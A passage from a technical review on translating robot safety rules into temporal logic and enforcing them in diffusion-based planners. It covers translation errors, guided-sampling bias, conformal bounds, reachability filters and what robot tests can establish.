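| 3 | $p_1$ | false | true | true |
| 4 | $p_2$ | false | false | true |

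An "until" ends as soon as its right-hand side holds. Here the right-hand side holds at step 0, because all three visits still lie ahead, so the ban on $p_3$ covers no steps.

The same is true of every trajectory that satisfies the formula. If the robot will visit a region after step 10, then it will also visit that region after step 0. The formula is therefore equivalent to $\Diamond p_0 \wedge \Diamond p_1 \wedge \Diamond p_2$. Their exact robustness is also equal, so guidance would not push the plan out of $p_3$ at all. A correct version needs a separate "until" for each region:

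$$(\neg p_3\,\mathsf{U}\,p_0) \wedge (\neg p_3\,\mathsf{U}\,p_1) \wedge (\neg p_3\,\mathsf{U}\,p_2)$$

### Which errors a program can catch

GPT-4 is several generations old, but people make similar mistakes. The LTLDoG paper contains two. The maze rule forbids only being in all three blocks at once, and the office formula reverses the order in its description. The paper's block-pushing rule, $\Box(\neg p_1 \wedge \neg p_3)$, is the same kind of avoidance rule and is written correctly, so the maze version is probably a misprint.

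Given that the blocks do not overlap, a program can prove that the printed maze rule is always true. A similar test would show that GPT-4's "visit $p_3$ last" is impossible to satisfy. Running the planner without guidance is another check, since a rule that it satisfies every time either needs no guidance or forbids nothing. None of these tests would detect the office slip, because going to the door and then the seat is a sensible rule. They would also miss the useless ban on $p_3$, because the rest of that formula still requires three visits.

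A formula can be well formed, possible to satisfy and not trivially true without having the intended meaning. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) presents a system that translates English into LTL. Of its formulas, 86.2% passed all three tests, but only 27.8% meant what was intended.

### Can people check a formula?

Someone who knows the intended meaning could check the formula by reading it before the robot uses it. In *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested how well people do this kind of check, with 55 adults, many of them new to formal logic. In a simple grid game, an agent had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one space of an opponent. The participants saw a map and an STL specification of 43 to 97 symbols, and had to decide whether every trajectory that satisfied the specification would win. They were right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

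Some participants had to draw example trajectories before answering, and some of those also learned whether their drawings satisfied the specification. Drawing roughly doubled the time they spent. Accuracy was 62% for people who only read the specification, 66% for those who drew without feedback, and 67% for those who drew with feedback, but these differences were not statistically significant.

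Examples can even mislead. When a specification allowed the agent to lose, the people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn trajectories that satisfied it. They had found ways to win within the rules, but they needed to find a way to lose. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023), an earlier study of 62 people, found an accuracy of only 45% and a bias towards approving specifications. For a safety norm, wrongly approving a specification is more dangerous than wrongly rejecting it.

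Specialists also make mistakes when they write formulas. For *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues surveyed people at a research symposium on LTLf. The respondents got about a third of their formulas wrong, though some may have rushed. Asked to express "red is on exactly once", several wrote ◇(*Red* ∧ ○□¬*Red*), which rules out red after that moment but not before it.

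Hurley and colleagues suggest showing people edge cases, such as trajectories that only just satisfy the formula. Given two candidate formulas, a program can also look for a trajectory that satisfies one and violates the other. The walk in the table above is such a trajectory for the two versions of "avoid $p_3$", and anyone who knows the norm can see that the walk breaks it. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) presents a method for learning LTLf formulas from a teacher who only labels traces and answers questions in ordinary language. The method has yet to be studied with human users.

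### How well language models translate rules

Current language models translate natural language into temporal logic much better than GPT-4 did. In November, Schön, Banse and colleagues tested two of them and a small translator of their own (*Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, 2026). The table gives the share of translations that were logically equivalent to the reference formula.

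| Translator | Robot errands | Unfamiliar nested formulas | Commands for a mine rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0% | 74.0% | 97.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.5% | 73.3% | 96.2% |
| Schön and colleagues' translator | 80.0% | 66.3% | 95.4% |

The small translator answers a series of questions by choosing from fixed options and assembles the formula from its answers, so its output is always well formed. It runs on a Raspberry Pi, so a robot can use it without an internet connection. The mine rover's commands combine only eleven families of rules, which probably helps explain the high scores.

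Complex formulas remain difficult. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026), the older Claude Opus 4.7 translated 67.7% of test sentences correctly, and all the models did worse as the formula's automaton grew. Opus 4.7 scored 48.4% when the sentences referred to coloured regions on a robot's map instead of abstract placeholders. Some of the difficulty came from the test sentences, which other language models had paraphrased. Bayat and colleagues had to correct 29.3% of the paraphrases by hand.

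Their system translates each formula back into English and asks the user to confirm it. This should catch some errors, but Hurley and colleagues cite research in which people reading specifications in ordinary language relied on intuition instead of logic.

A common error is to reverse a rule that contains "only". "Enter the server room only if you have permission" means □(*ServerRoom* ⇒ *Permission*). The reverse, □(*Permission* ⇒ *ServerRoom*), lets the robot in without permission and requires it to be in the room whenever it has permission. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), language models often reversed an if-then in this way. Given a rule that only the person who started a call may talk and the others may only listen, they also often left out one half of the rule.

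STL adds the problem of when each time limit starts. "Reach the charger within 60 seconds and stay out of the kitchen for 30 seconds" has two readings:

$$\Diamond_{[0,60]}\textit{Charger} \wedge \Box_{[0,30]}\neg\textit{Kitchen} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \Diamond_{[0,60]}\big(\textit{Charger} \wedge \Box_{[0,30]}\neg\textit{Kitchen}\big)$$

The 30 seconds start immediately in the first formula and when the robot reaches the charger in the second. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) reports a small test in which ChatGPT had to list the possible readings of five ambiguous sentences. Of its 14 formulas, 11 matched a valid reading, and the main error was attaching a condition to the wrong time. In *ReasonSTL* (2026), training on the task raised a small model's accuracy on English sentences from 7% to 42%, though the scoring may have rejected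 some correct formulas written differently from the reference.

### From benchmark sentences to traffic law

Some sentences have no single correct translation. "First go to A, then proceed to B and stay there" might forbid visiting B before A, or it might only require a visit to A followed by a stay in B. In *NeuroSTAR*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) prefer the stricter reading, because the writer presumably included "first" for a reason, but they found that two popular benchmarks consistently use the looser one. Excluding sentences for which the two readings differ removed 31% of the pairs in those benchmarks.

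Saha and colleagues also studied 108 sections of Virginia's driving code, which average 273 words, compared with nine for a typical benchmark sentence. They ran two language models at two settings each, which gave four formulas per text. The four formulas had the same meaning for 86.7% of the benchmark sentences but only 25.0% of the Virginia sections.

Their system, NeuroSTAR, uses these disagreements to improve the formulas. It compiles each formula into an automaton and finds traces that some accept and others reject. A language model then judges whether the original text permits each trace, and the generators revise their formulas accordingly. In the two benchmarks without the ambiguous sentences, 96.4% and 100% of the final formulas were correct.

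No reference formulas exist for most of the driving code, so Saha and colleagues had human reviewers check one shortest violating trace for each law. For 89 of 106 laws, most reviewers agreed that the trace broke the law. This test can reveal a formula that forbids something legal, but not one that permits something illegal. GPT-4's "avoid $p_3$" formula would pass because in its shortest violating trace the robot visits nothing, which also breaks the intended norm.

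The section on approaching emergency vehicles requires drivers to respond "as quickly as traffic and highway conditions permit". NeuroSTAR translates this as "eventually", so a car that waits until the end of the trace would still satisfy that part of the formula. The driver must then remain stopped until the emergency vehicle has passed. NeuroSTAR uses a weak "until" for this, which a driver who stays stopped satisfies even if the vehicle never passes. Under an ordinary "until", that driver would violate the rule because of an event someone else controls.

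### Exceptions and duties after a violation

A simple exception is easy to write as a formula. "Never enter the server room except during a fire" becomes □(*ServerRoom* ⇒ *Fire*). But if the fire ends while the robot is inside, the robot immediately breaks the rule, so the formula needs another clause that gives it time to leave. In legal texts, the exception may be in a different section from the rule, so NeuroSTAR gives its language models the text of every section that a law refers to.

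Duties that arise after a violation are harder to express. Suppose a robot must stay out of the kitchen, but if it does go in, it must report this. The obvious formula is

$$\Box\neg\textit{Kitchen} \;\wedge\; \Box(\textit{Kitchen} \Rightarrow \Diamond\textit{Report})$$

The second half of the formula has no effect. If the robot stays out, it has nothing to report. If it goes in, progression returns *false* whether or not the robot reports the entry, so the formula gives it no reason to report.

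Robustness does not help either. At each step, the second half takes the larger of two values, one for being outside the kitchen and one for reporting later, so it can never be lower than the first half. The minimum of the two halves therefore always equals the first.

The planner has to keep the two rules separate and still enforce the second after the robot breaks the first. It can't drop the first rule, because the robot could then enter the kitchen at any time, as long as it reported each visit.

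### Priorities and conflicts

Joining rules with "and" also makes them equally important. A weighted sum of their robustness values can give some rules more influence, but then a good result on a minor rule can make up for a violation of a major one. If a plan scores −0.1 for keeping its distance from a person and +0.5 for keeping clear of a table, the unweighted sum is +0.4, which is positive even though the plan violates the first rule. Similarly, restraining bolts, a reinforcement learning technique, give an agent extra rewards for satisfying LTLf formulas, but a large enough task reward can outweigh them.

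A strict ranking of the rules avoids this. The planner compares plans on the most important rule first and considers the next rule only if the plans tie. Exact margins almost never tie, so the comparison should use the verdicts, or stop counting a margin once it is large enough.

If two rules contradict each other, guidance may settle on an odd compromise. Suppose one user tells the dog to visit the kitchen and another tells it never to enter. Let $m$ be the dog's deepest position in the kitchen, which is negative if it stays outside. The combined robustness is

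$$\min(m, -m) = -|m|$$

The highest possible value is zero, which the dog reaches by going exactly as far as the kitchen's boundary. Guidance would therefore tend to send it to the doorway, which neither user asked for.

A satisfiability check would detect this contradiction before the robot moves. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) describes efficiently checking the consistency of a set of STL requirements as an important open problem.

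Other conflicts appear only in certain situations. The rules "if the alarm sounds, go to the exit" and "never go to the exit" are consistent as long as the alarm never sounds, so a plain satisfiability check passes them. To find the conflict, an engineer has to add "eventually *Alarm*" and run the check again.

A single rule can have the same defect. Greenman and colleagues give the example □(*Red* ⇒ ○(¬*Red* ∧ ○*Red*)), which requires every red light to be followed by another two steps later, so no finite trace containing a red light can satisfy it. Seven of the answers in their survey did not account for this.

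### What counts as "clean" or "near a person"

Feng and colleagues introduce LTLDoG with the rule "avoid the kitchen until you are clean", but all the propositions in their experiments refer to regions. An engineer could define "clean" as having visited a washing station, but a robot could go there without washing. The engineer could instead train a classifier on camera images, but the classifier will sometimes be wrong.

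Many everyday words also need a threshold. In the test with the can, Zoellner and colleagues defined "upright" as a tilt of less than 5 degrees. A full cup might need a stricter limit, while a sealed can may be safe on its side. Zoellner and colleagues also describe a user who tells a robot to space the dishes in a dishwasher "far apart". Someone would have to turn that phrase into a distance. For "near a person", the engineer must also decide where to measure from. If the limit is 1 metre from the robot's centre, an extended arm can come much closer to the person than that.

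How much harm a wrong label does depends on the formula. In ¬*Kitchen* U *Clean*, a single false reading of *Clean* moves the automaton to *fulfilled* and lifts the ban permanently. If a dirty robot's classifier makes this mistake in 1% of time steps, independently each time, the chance that the ban has gone after 100 steps is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

Requiring three positive readings in a row would reduce this to about 0.01% if the errors were independent, but errors in successive images rarely are. If the dirt is on a side that the camera can't see, every reading will be wrong.

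Under the rule "never go near a person", a missed detection affects only the steps where it occurs, and the planner can react as soon as the detector detects the person. But if the detector never detects someone lying on the floor, *NearPerson* stays false and the robot can drive into them without violating the formula.

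## What can be guaranteed and where each guarantee stops

Any guarantee that a robot obeys a formula assumes that the labels are right, so even a perfect planner can violate the formula if a person on the floor goes undetected. Most systems only make violations less likely. Some come with a proof about the finished plan, and a few with a proof about the robot's motion under strict assumptions.

| System | When the rule can change | Temporal rules that fit | What it enforces or proves | Main assumptions | Computing cost |
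|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTLDoG-S, Feng and colleagues | Any time | Any LTLf formula | Nothing proved | Differentiable labels, varied training data | A gradient through the diffusion network at every denoising step |
| LTLDoG-R | Any time, within trained templates | Formulas like those in training | Nothing proved | An accurate second network | One extra network call per denoising step |
| DOPPLER | Any time, within trained templates | Co-safe formulas | Exact record of what remains, no proof of success | Correct labels, an accurate critic | A batch of short plans at each replanning |
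| Automaton and event predictor, Zoellner and colleagues | Any time, with known propositions | Formulas with a deterministic Büchi automaton | Exact record of progress, no proof of success | Correct labels, an accurate predictor | A batch of action chunks and a small network |
| CTG | Any time | STL with useful gradients | Nothing proved | An accurate vehicle model | 9.28 s per decision in one adaptation |
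| Timed waypoints | Any time | STL with deadlines | A plan that meets the timetable and every ban satisfies the formula | The robot can follow the plan | 0.6–5.6 s per plan in mazes |
| Logic-VLA | Any time, within trained kinds of formula | STL without "until" | Nothing proved | Formulas resemble those in training | Mostly in training |
| SafeDiffuser | Any time | "Always avoid" | Every planned position ends up allowed | Known barrier function, small steps, a solvable program | 0.007 s per denoising step, far more with a general solver |
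| DiRecT, Giaretta and colleagues | Any time | "Always" constraints, in tests | The finished plan is allowed | The last solver call succeeds | 18 s for a long plan, 0.7 s for a short one |
| AEGIS | Any time | Keeping clear of one obstacle | The gripper does not hit the obstacle | Ellipsoids enclose both | 0.36 ms per action |
| Distribution shaping, Yüksel and Aksaray | After building a new second policy, if needed | STL with a time limit | The whole run satisfies the formula | Exact motion model, a second policy that can succeed | A simulated continuation for every possible action |

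A Büchi automaton accepts an infinite run if the run keeps returning to an accepting state. Some rules, such as "eventually stay at the charger forever", cannot be expressed by a deterministic Büchi automaton.

The computation times come from different computers and tasks, so only their orders of magnitude can be compared. But Giaretta and colleagues timed several methods in the same maze. Gradient guidance took 3.6 seconds per plan, a fifth of DiRecT's time, but only 4 of 100 guided runs were safe, compared with 97 for DiRecT.

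### Labels and soft scores

A robot can break a rule even when its planner follows the formula correctly, because the labels given to the planner may be wrong. For example, a single false reading of "clean" permanently lifts the kitchen ban. A check on the plan cannot detect this error if it uses the same labels.

The soft score is easier to repair, because an exact check of the finished plan catches its errors.

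The estimated clean trajectory causes more trouble, because it determines which plans the sampler produces in the first place.

### The error in guided sampling

LTLDoG-S checks a single estimated plan, a shortcut that comes from diffusion posterior sampling. *Multilevel and Sequential Monte Carlo for Training-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2026) gives an example with two clusters of data in which the shortcut overstates the chance of meeting the condition whenever the true chance is above one half and understates it whenever the true chance is below one half.

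A better-trained network would not solve the problem. In *Diffusion-Based Posterior Sampling*, Porteous, Parulekar and colleagues (2026) derived an exact formula for the bias that remains even with perfect scores. In their example, the samples should split evenly between two clusters, but the sampler put about 99% in the cluster nearer the constraint. It also pulled the samples within each cluster towards the constraint.

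Porteous and colleagues also explain why guidance becomes unstable when a constraint is nearly hard. In the standard algorithm, the guidance gets stronger as the denoising steps get smaller, so the sample keeps overshooting the constraint whatever the step size. Stopping the guidance early avoids the oscillation but introduces a bias. They propose implicit updates, which use the gradient at the end point of each step instead of the starting point.

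How much this matters for a robot is debatable. Someone reconstructing a medical image may need to know how likely each possible image is, but a robot needs only one good plan. *Rethinking Diffusion Posterior Sampling* (2025) argues that diffusion posterior sampling behaves more like a search for the most probable answer than like sampling, which also explains why its samples vary so little. This lack of variety may be acceptable for the first plan, but it is a handicap when that plan fails and the next ones take the same route.

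Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, find a similar division in simple cases. Guidance as used in practice pushes samples too hard within a cluster and fails to select the clusters with the highest reward. Weakening the guidance on a suitable schedule reduces the first problem, and generating several samples and keeping the best helps with the second. For the dog, this suggests using guidance to adjust a route and selection to choose between routes.

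### When exact sampling is too hard

If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, no fast algorithm can remove the error in every case. *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (Gupta, Jalal and colleagues, 2024) shows this for sampling from a diffusion model given noisy linear measurements of the sample. Fixing some positions in a trajectory is a task of this kind.

The argument uses a one-way function $f$, which is easy to compute but hard to invert. Suppose the first half of each data example is a random string $s$ and the second half is $f(s)$. Generating an example is easy because it only requires drawing $s$ and computing $f(s)$. But with the second half fixed, generating a matching first half requires inverting $f$. The full proof encodes $f(s)$ in small offsets of the data, so that a network of reasonable size can still represent the scores.

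If one-way functions exist, every algorithm needs more than polynomial time on some such problems. Under a stronger assumption, the required time grows exponentially with the number of measurements. Rejection sampling, which generates unguided samples until one fits, is then close to the best possible general method.

Recordings of a robot dog do not contain a cryptographic puzzle, however. Xun, Gupta and Price (2025), in *Posterior Sampling by Combining Diffusion Models with Annealed Langevin Dynamics*, call the hard case "adversarial, bizarre". They prove that sampling is efficient if the algorithm starts from a rough estimate of the answer and the distribution is nearly single-peaked around that estimate. In a simplified version of the hard case, a rough estimate already identifies $s$, which makes the remaining sampling easy.

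The only difficulty may therefore be finding the right neighbourhood, which for a robot would mean deciding which side of the table to pass or when to visit the kitchen. The timetable search makes some of these decisions before the diffusion model starts, which may be one reason it did so much better than guidance. The theorem does not cover temporal formulas.

Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards*, show how the difficulty depends on the form of the reward. A linear reward $v \cdot \tau$ is easy. In the notation used for LTLDoG, the exact guided score is

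$$\frac{v}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_i}} + s_\theta\!\left(\tau^i + \frac{1-\bar\alpha_i}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_i}}\,v,\ i\right)$$

so the program only has to shift the network's input and add a constant. If we expand this expression for small $v$, the first correction to the ordinary score is exactly LTLDoG-S's gradient. The exact version is also cheaper, because it doesn't differentiate through the network.

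A drone's margin below its height limit at one chosen step is linear, so this formula applies to it. The rule "always stay below the limit" uses the smallest margin over all steps, which is not linear. Even for a single step, exact sampling only gives more weight to plans that satisfy the limit and does not exclude the others.

Even a reward that only penalises the square of a single linear quantity can be intractable. Moitra and colleagues prove this with the partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers splits into two groups with equal sums. Their proof requires exponentially large penalties, so it leaves open whether moderate penalties are easier.

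Parulekar, Rout and colleagues (2025) pursue a weaker goal in *Efficient Approximate Posterior Sampling with Annealed Langevin Monte Carlo*. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time and generates samples whose distribution is close to the correct one for a slightly blurred version of the data and locally accurate for the original data. Local accuracy alone would not ensure that separate routes are sampled in the right proportions, but closeness on the blurred data helps with that.

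The proof requires a smooth, convex penalty. The rule "be in the kitchen at step 40" can have such a penalty if the kitchen is a circle. "Stay out of the passageway" can't, because the midpoint between two safe positions on opposite sides of the passageway may lie inside it. Rules that use "eventually" have a similar problem, since averaging a trajectory that visits a place early with one that visits it late may produce a trajectory that never visits it. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to most of the safety norms discussed here.

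### Checking the finished plan

Even if the sampler doesn't sample correctly, a program can test each finished plan with exact robustness or an automaton, reject those that fail and sample again. Every plan that passes satisfies the formula at the planned time steps, assuming the labels are correct.

In the medium maze, 68.4% of LTLDoG-S's plans for unseen formulas passed. If five samples were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be

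$$1 - (1-0.684)^5 \approx 99.7\%$$

The real figure would be lower because the 68.4% is an average over many formulas, some of which are impossible to satisfy from the robot's starting position. In the extreme case where 68.4% of the formulas always succeed and the others never do, five samples are no better than one. The successes of *Vision-TL-Action* were similarly concentrated on certain formulas.

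The check certifies only the plan, as do the proofs for SafeDiffuser and DiRecT. In the same test, 28.7% of runs satisfied the formula in execution. Even if all of those runs followed plans that passed the check, rejecting the plans that failed would raise execution satisfaction to only about 42%, despite a planning rate near 100%.

Sampling unguided plans and rejecting those that fail is slower than guidance, but may give plans that the robot can follow better. Diffuser's plans passed 11.6% of the time in this maze, so it would need 47 independent samples to reach the same 99.7%. When executed, its plans satisfied the formula 10.1% of the time, so at most 87% of the passing plans worked. Much of this difference may come from easy formulas, which Diffuser sometimes satisfies by accident. For a rule that one plan in 10,000 satisfies, rejection alone would need 10,000 samples on average.

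### Allowing for errors in the motion

By Fainekos and Pappas's theorem, a plan's robustness is also the tracking error it can tolerate. The remaining task is to find out how often the robot keeps its tracking error within that limit.

Conformal prediction can bound the error without assuming a particular error distribution. An engineer records runs that were not used in training and notes the largest error in each. With 99 such runs and a target of 95%, the bound is the 95th smallest of these errors. If the next run is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that the order of the runs carries no information, its error stays within the bound at every step with probability at least 95%.

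*JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, November 2026) applies this idea to simulated parking. Its world model predicts how a compact description of the camera image will change, and another network converts the prediction into the vehicle's motion. Conformal prediction then places a tube around the predicted motion. The planner keeps the part of a manoeuvre from which the vehicle can still stop safely, wherever in the tube it really is.

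The tests had 288 trials, with a car, a tractor-trailer and a photorealistic scene. The full system had no violations, but without the shield, 34.4% of the tractor-trailer trials were unsafe. The shield also raised the success rate for that vehicle from 60.4% to 82.3%.

The theorem covers less than the tests, because it applies only to a single plan that the vehicle follows without replanning, and only to the moments between blocks of actions. It also assumes that the system reads the obstacles correctly from the image. The 95% in the example above is an average over runs. If errors were independent, 20 consecutive plans would all stay in their tubes only 36% of the time.

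Choosing a plan can also break the exchangeability assumption. A planner that compares many candidates tends to pick one whose predicted motion looks better than its real motion. For the same reason, a bound calibrated on unguided plans may not hold for guided ones, which are more likely to stray from the training data. An engineer should calibrate on plans that the complete system has chosen.

*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) uses similar bounds to calculate the set of states that a policy might reach at each time step. If none of these sets touches an unsafe region, the policy is safe with the chosen probability.

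### Checking everything that could happen next

A reachability check can also use fixed limits instead of probabilities. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer et al., 2025) describes PACS, a filter for diffusion policies that work near people. PACS calculates every position the robot and a nearby person could reach, given limits on the person's speed and acceleration and on measurement and tracking errors.

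PACS turns a chunk of actions into a smooth path and adds a braking manoeuvre to the next short piece of it. If the piece and the braking manoeuvre together are safe whatever the person does within the limits, the robot continues along the path. Otherwise it carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check. The check runs up to 1,000 times a second. To pass, depending on the task, the robot must either have stopped before any possible contact or have too little energy to cause pain or injury.

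Braking keeps the robot on the path the policy chose, so the camera images and joint angles stay similar to those in the demonstrations. Because the policy receives no information about speed, it can continue after a stop. A control barrier function instead pushes the arm aside, into positions that the demonstrations may not contain.

In three simulated tasks with a moving obstacle, the average success rate was 4% with a barrier function, 69% to 72% with PACS and 91% with an unsafe controller. Römer and colleagues also tested PACS on a real arm that sorted blocks beside a person, took blocks from a moving hand and fed someone with a fork.

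PACS's guarantee covers contact, not temporal rules. Braking can also help a robot obey the rule "never enter the passageway", but it doesn't help with "visit the kitchen within 60 seconds".

A runtime monitor, such as the automaton that Zoellner and colleagues used in their trials on a real arm, can supply the missing record of the rule. It detects a violation or an unfinished task in the actual run, including errors that a check of the plan would miss. However, a monitor that only reads past labels reports a violation only after it has happened. To prevent one, the system also needs a prediction and a fallback controller that can still act in time.

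### When the plan ends

A safe plan can end just before an unavoidable violation. Suppose the dog must never enter the server room, and its plan ends 10 centimetres from the door with the dog moving towards it at 1 metre per second. Every planned position is outside the room, so the plan has a positive robustness. But if the dog brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it needs

$$\frac{1^2}{2 \times 2} = 0.25 \text{ metres}$$

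to stop. Unless it can turn away in time, no next plan is safe.

Control engineers call the missing property recursive feasibility, which means that if a safe plan exists now, one will exist at every later step. The usual remedy is to require each plan to end in a terminal set, a set of safe states that the robot can remain in indefinitely, such as standing still outside the server room. If the planner later fails to find a better plan, the robot can finish its old one and stay where it is.

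The review *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) notes that the terminal set can be small and simple because the plan leading to it enlarges the region where the robot is safe. A backup policy can provide that plan. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) defines a backup policy as a controller that can bring the robot from surrounding states to the terminal set within a fixed time, without leaving the safe region, and then keeps it there.

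A diffusion planner can run this check during generation. *Safe Model Predictive Diffusion with Shielding* (Kim, Majd and colleagues, 2025) applies a safety shield to every sample during denoising. The planner produced trajectories for tractor-trailers in less than a second, and JEPA-Shield later adapted the shield.

New information can invalidate the guarantee. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) points out that a plan that is safe on the current map may have no safe continuation after the sensors detect another obstacle. A planner can treat unseen areas as occupied, but this slows the robot. When people are moving nearby, even a stationary robot can be in someone's way.

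For a temporal rule, the terminal set must include the automaton's state. A robot dog standing in an empty corridor is safe in the ordinary sense, but it can't stay there if it still has to reach the kitchen by a deadline. Its plan must end with a clear route to the kitchen and enough time to get there.

The second policy in distribution shaping provides such a route and also serves as the fallback controller, but the method's proof holds only until the formula's time limit. In one demonstration by Yüksel and Aksaray, the formula banned the bedroom for 160 steps of a run that could last 500, so the large model could send the robot there after step 160. An engineer who wants a permanent ban has to keep enforcing it after the formula's other requirements expire.

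Recurring duties, such as returning to a charger, need a different condition. *Filtering for Liveness* (2026) describes a filter that keeps the robot in states from which a backup controller can return it to a chosen set within a fixed time. If that set were the charging position, the robot could move freely as long as it could still get back in time.

### What a test can establish

Tests on the complete system can reveal errors that no proof covers, but most robot studies have too few runs to rule out rare violations. In the test with the can, 2 of the 50 guided runs broke the rule. This is clearly an improvement over the unguided policy, but the exact 95% confidence interval for the violation rate is still wide, from about 0.5% to 14%.

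A test with no violations also leaves some uncertainty. If the true violation rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ independent runs without one is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the one-sided 95% upper bound

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Runs without a violation | Upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 (DiRecT on a simulated arm) | 3.0% |
| 200 (one setting of distribution shaping) | 1.5% |
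| 288 (JEPA-Shield) | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A robot that breaks the rule in 5.8% of runs and makes ten runs a day would break it on nearly half of all days. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 250 hours of five-minute runs without a violation.

These bounds apply only to conditions like those in the test. JEPA-Shield's 288 trials cover three settings, so the 1.0% applies to that mixture, not to each setting. A different formula, building or camera would need a new test.

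More runs tighten the bound but do not make a test more realistic. They would not correct for Feng and colleagues' selection of feasible plans for the robot dog, and they would never show how a real robot's wheels slip if the simulator follows the program's own motion model.
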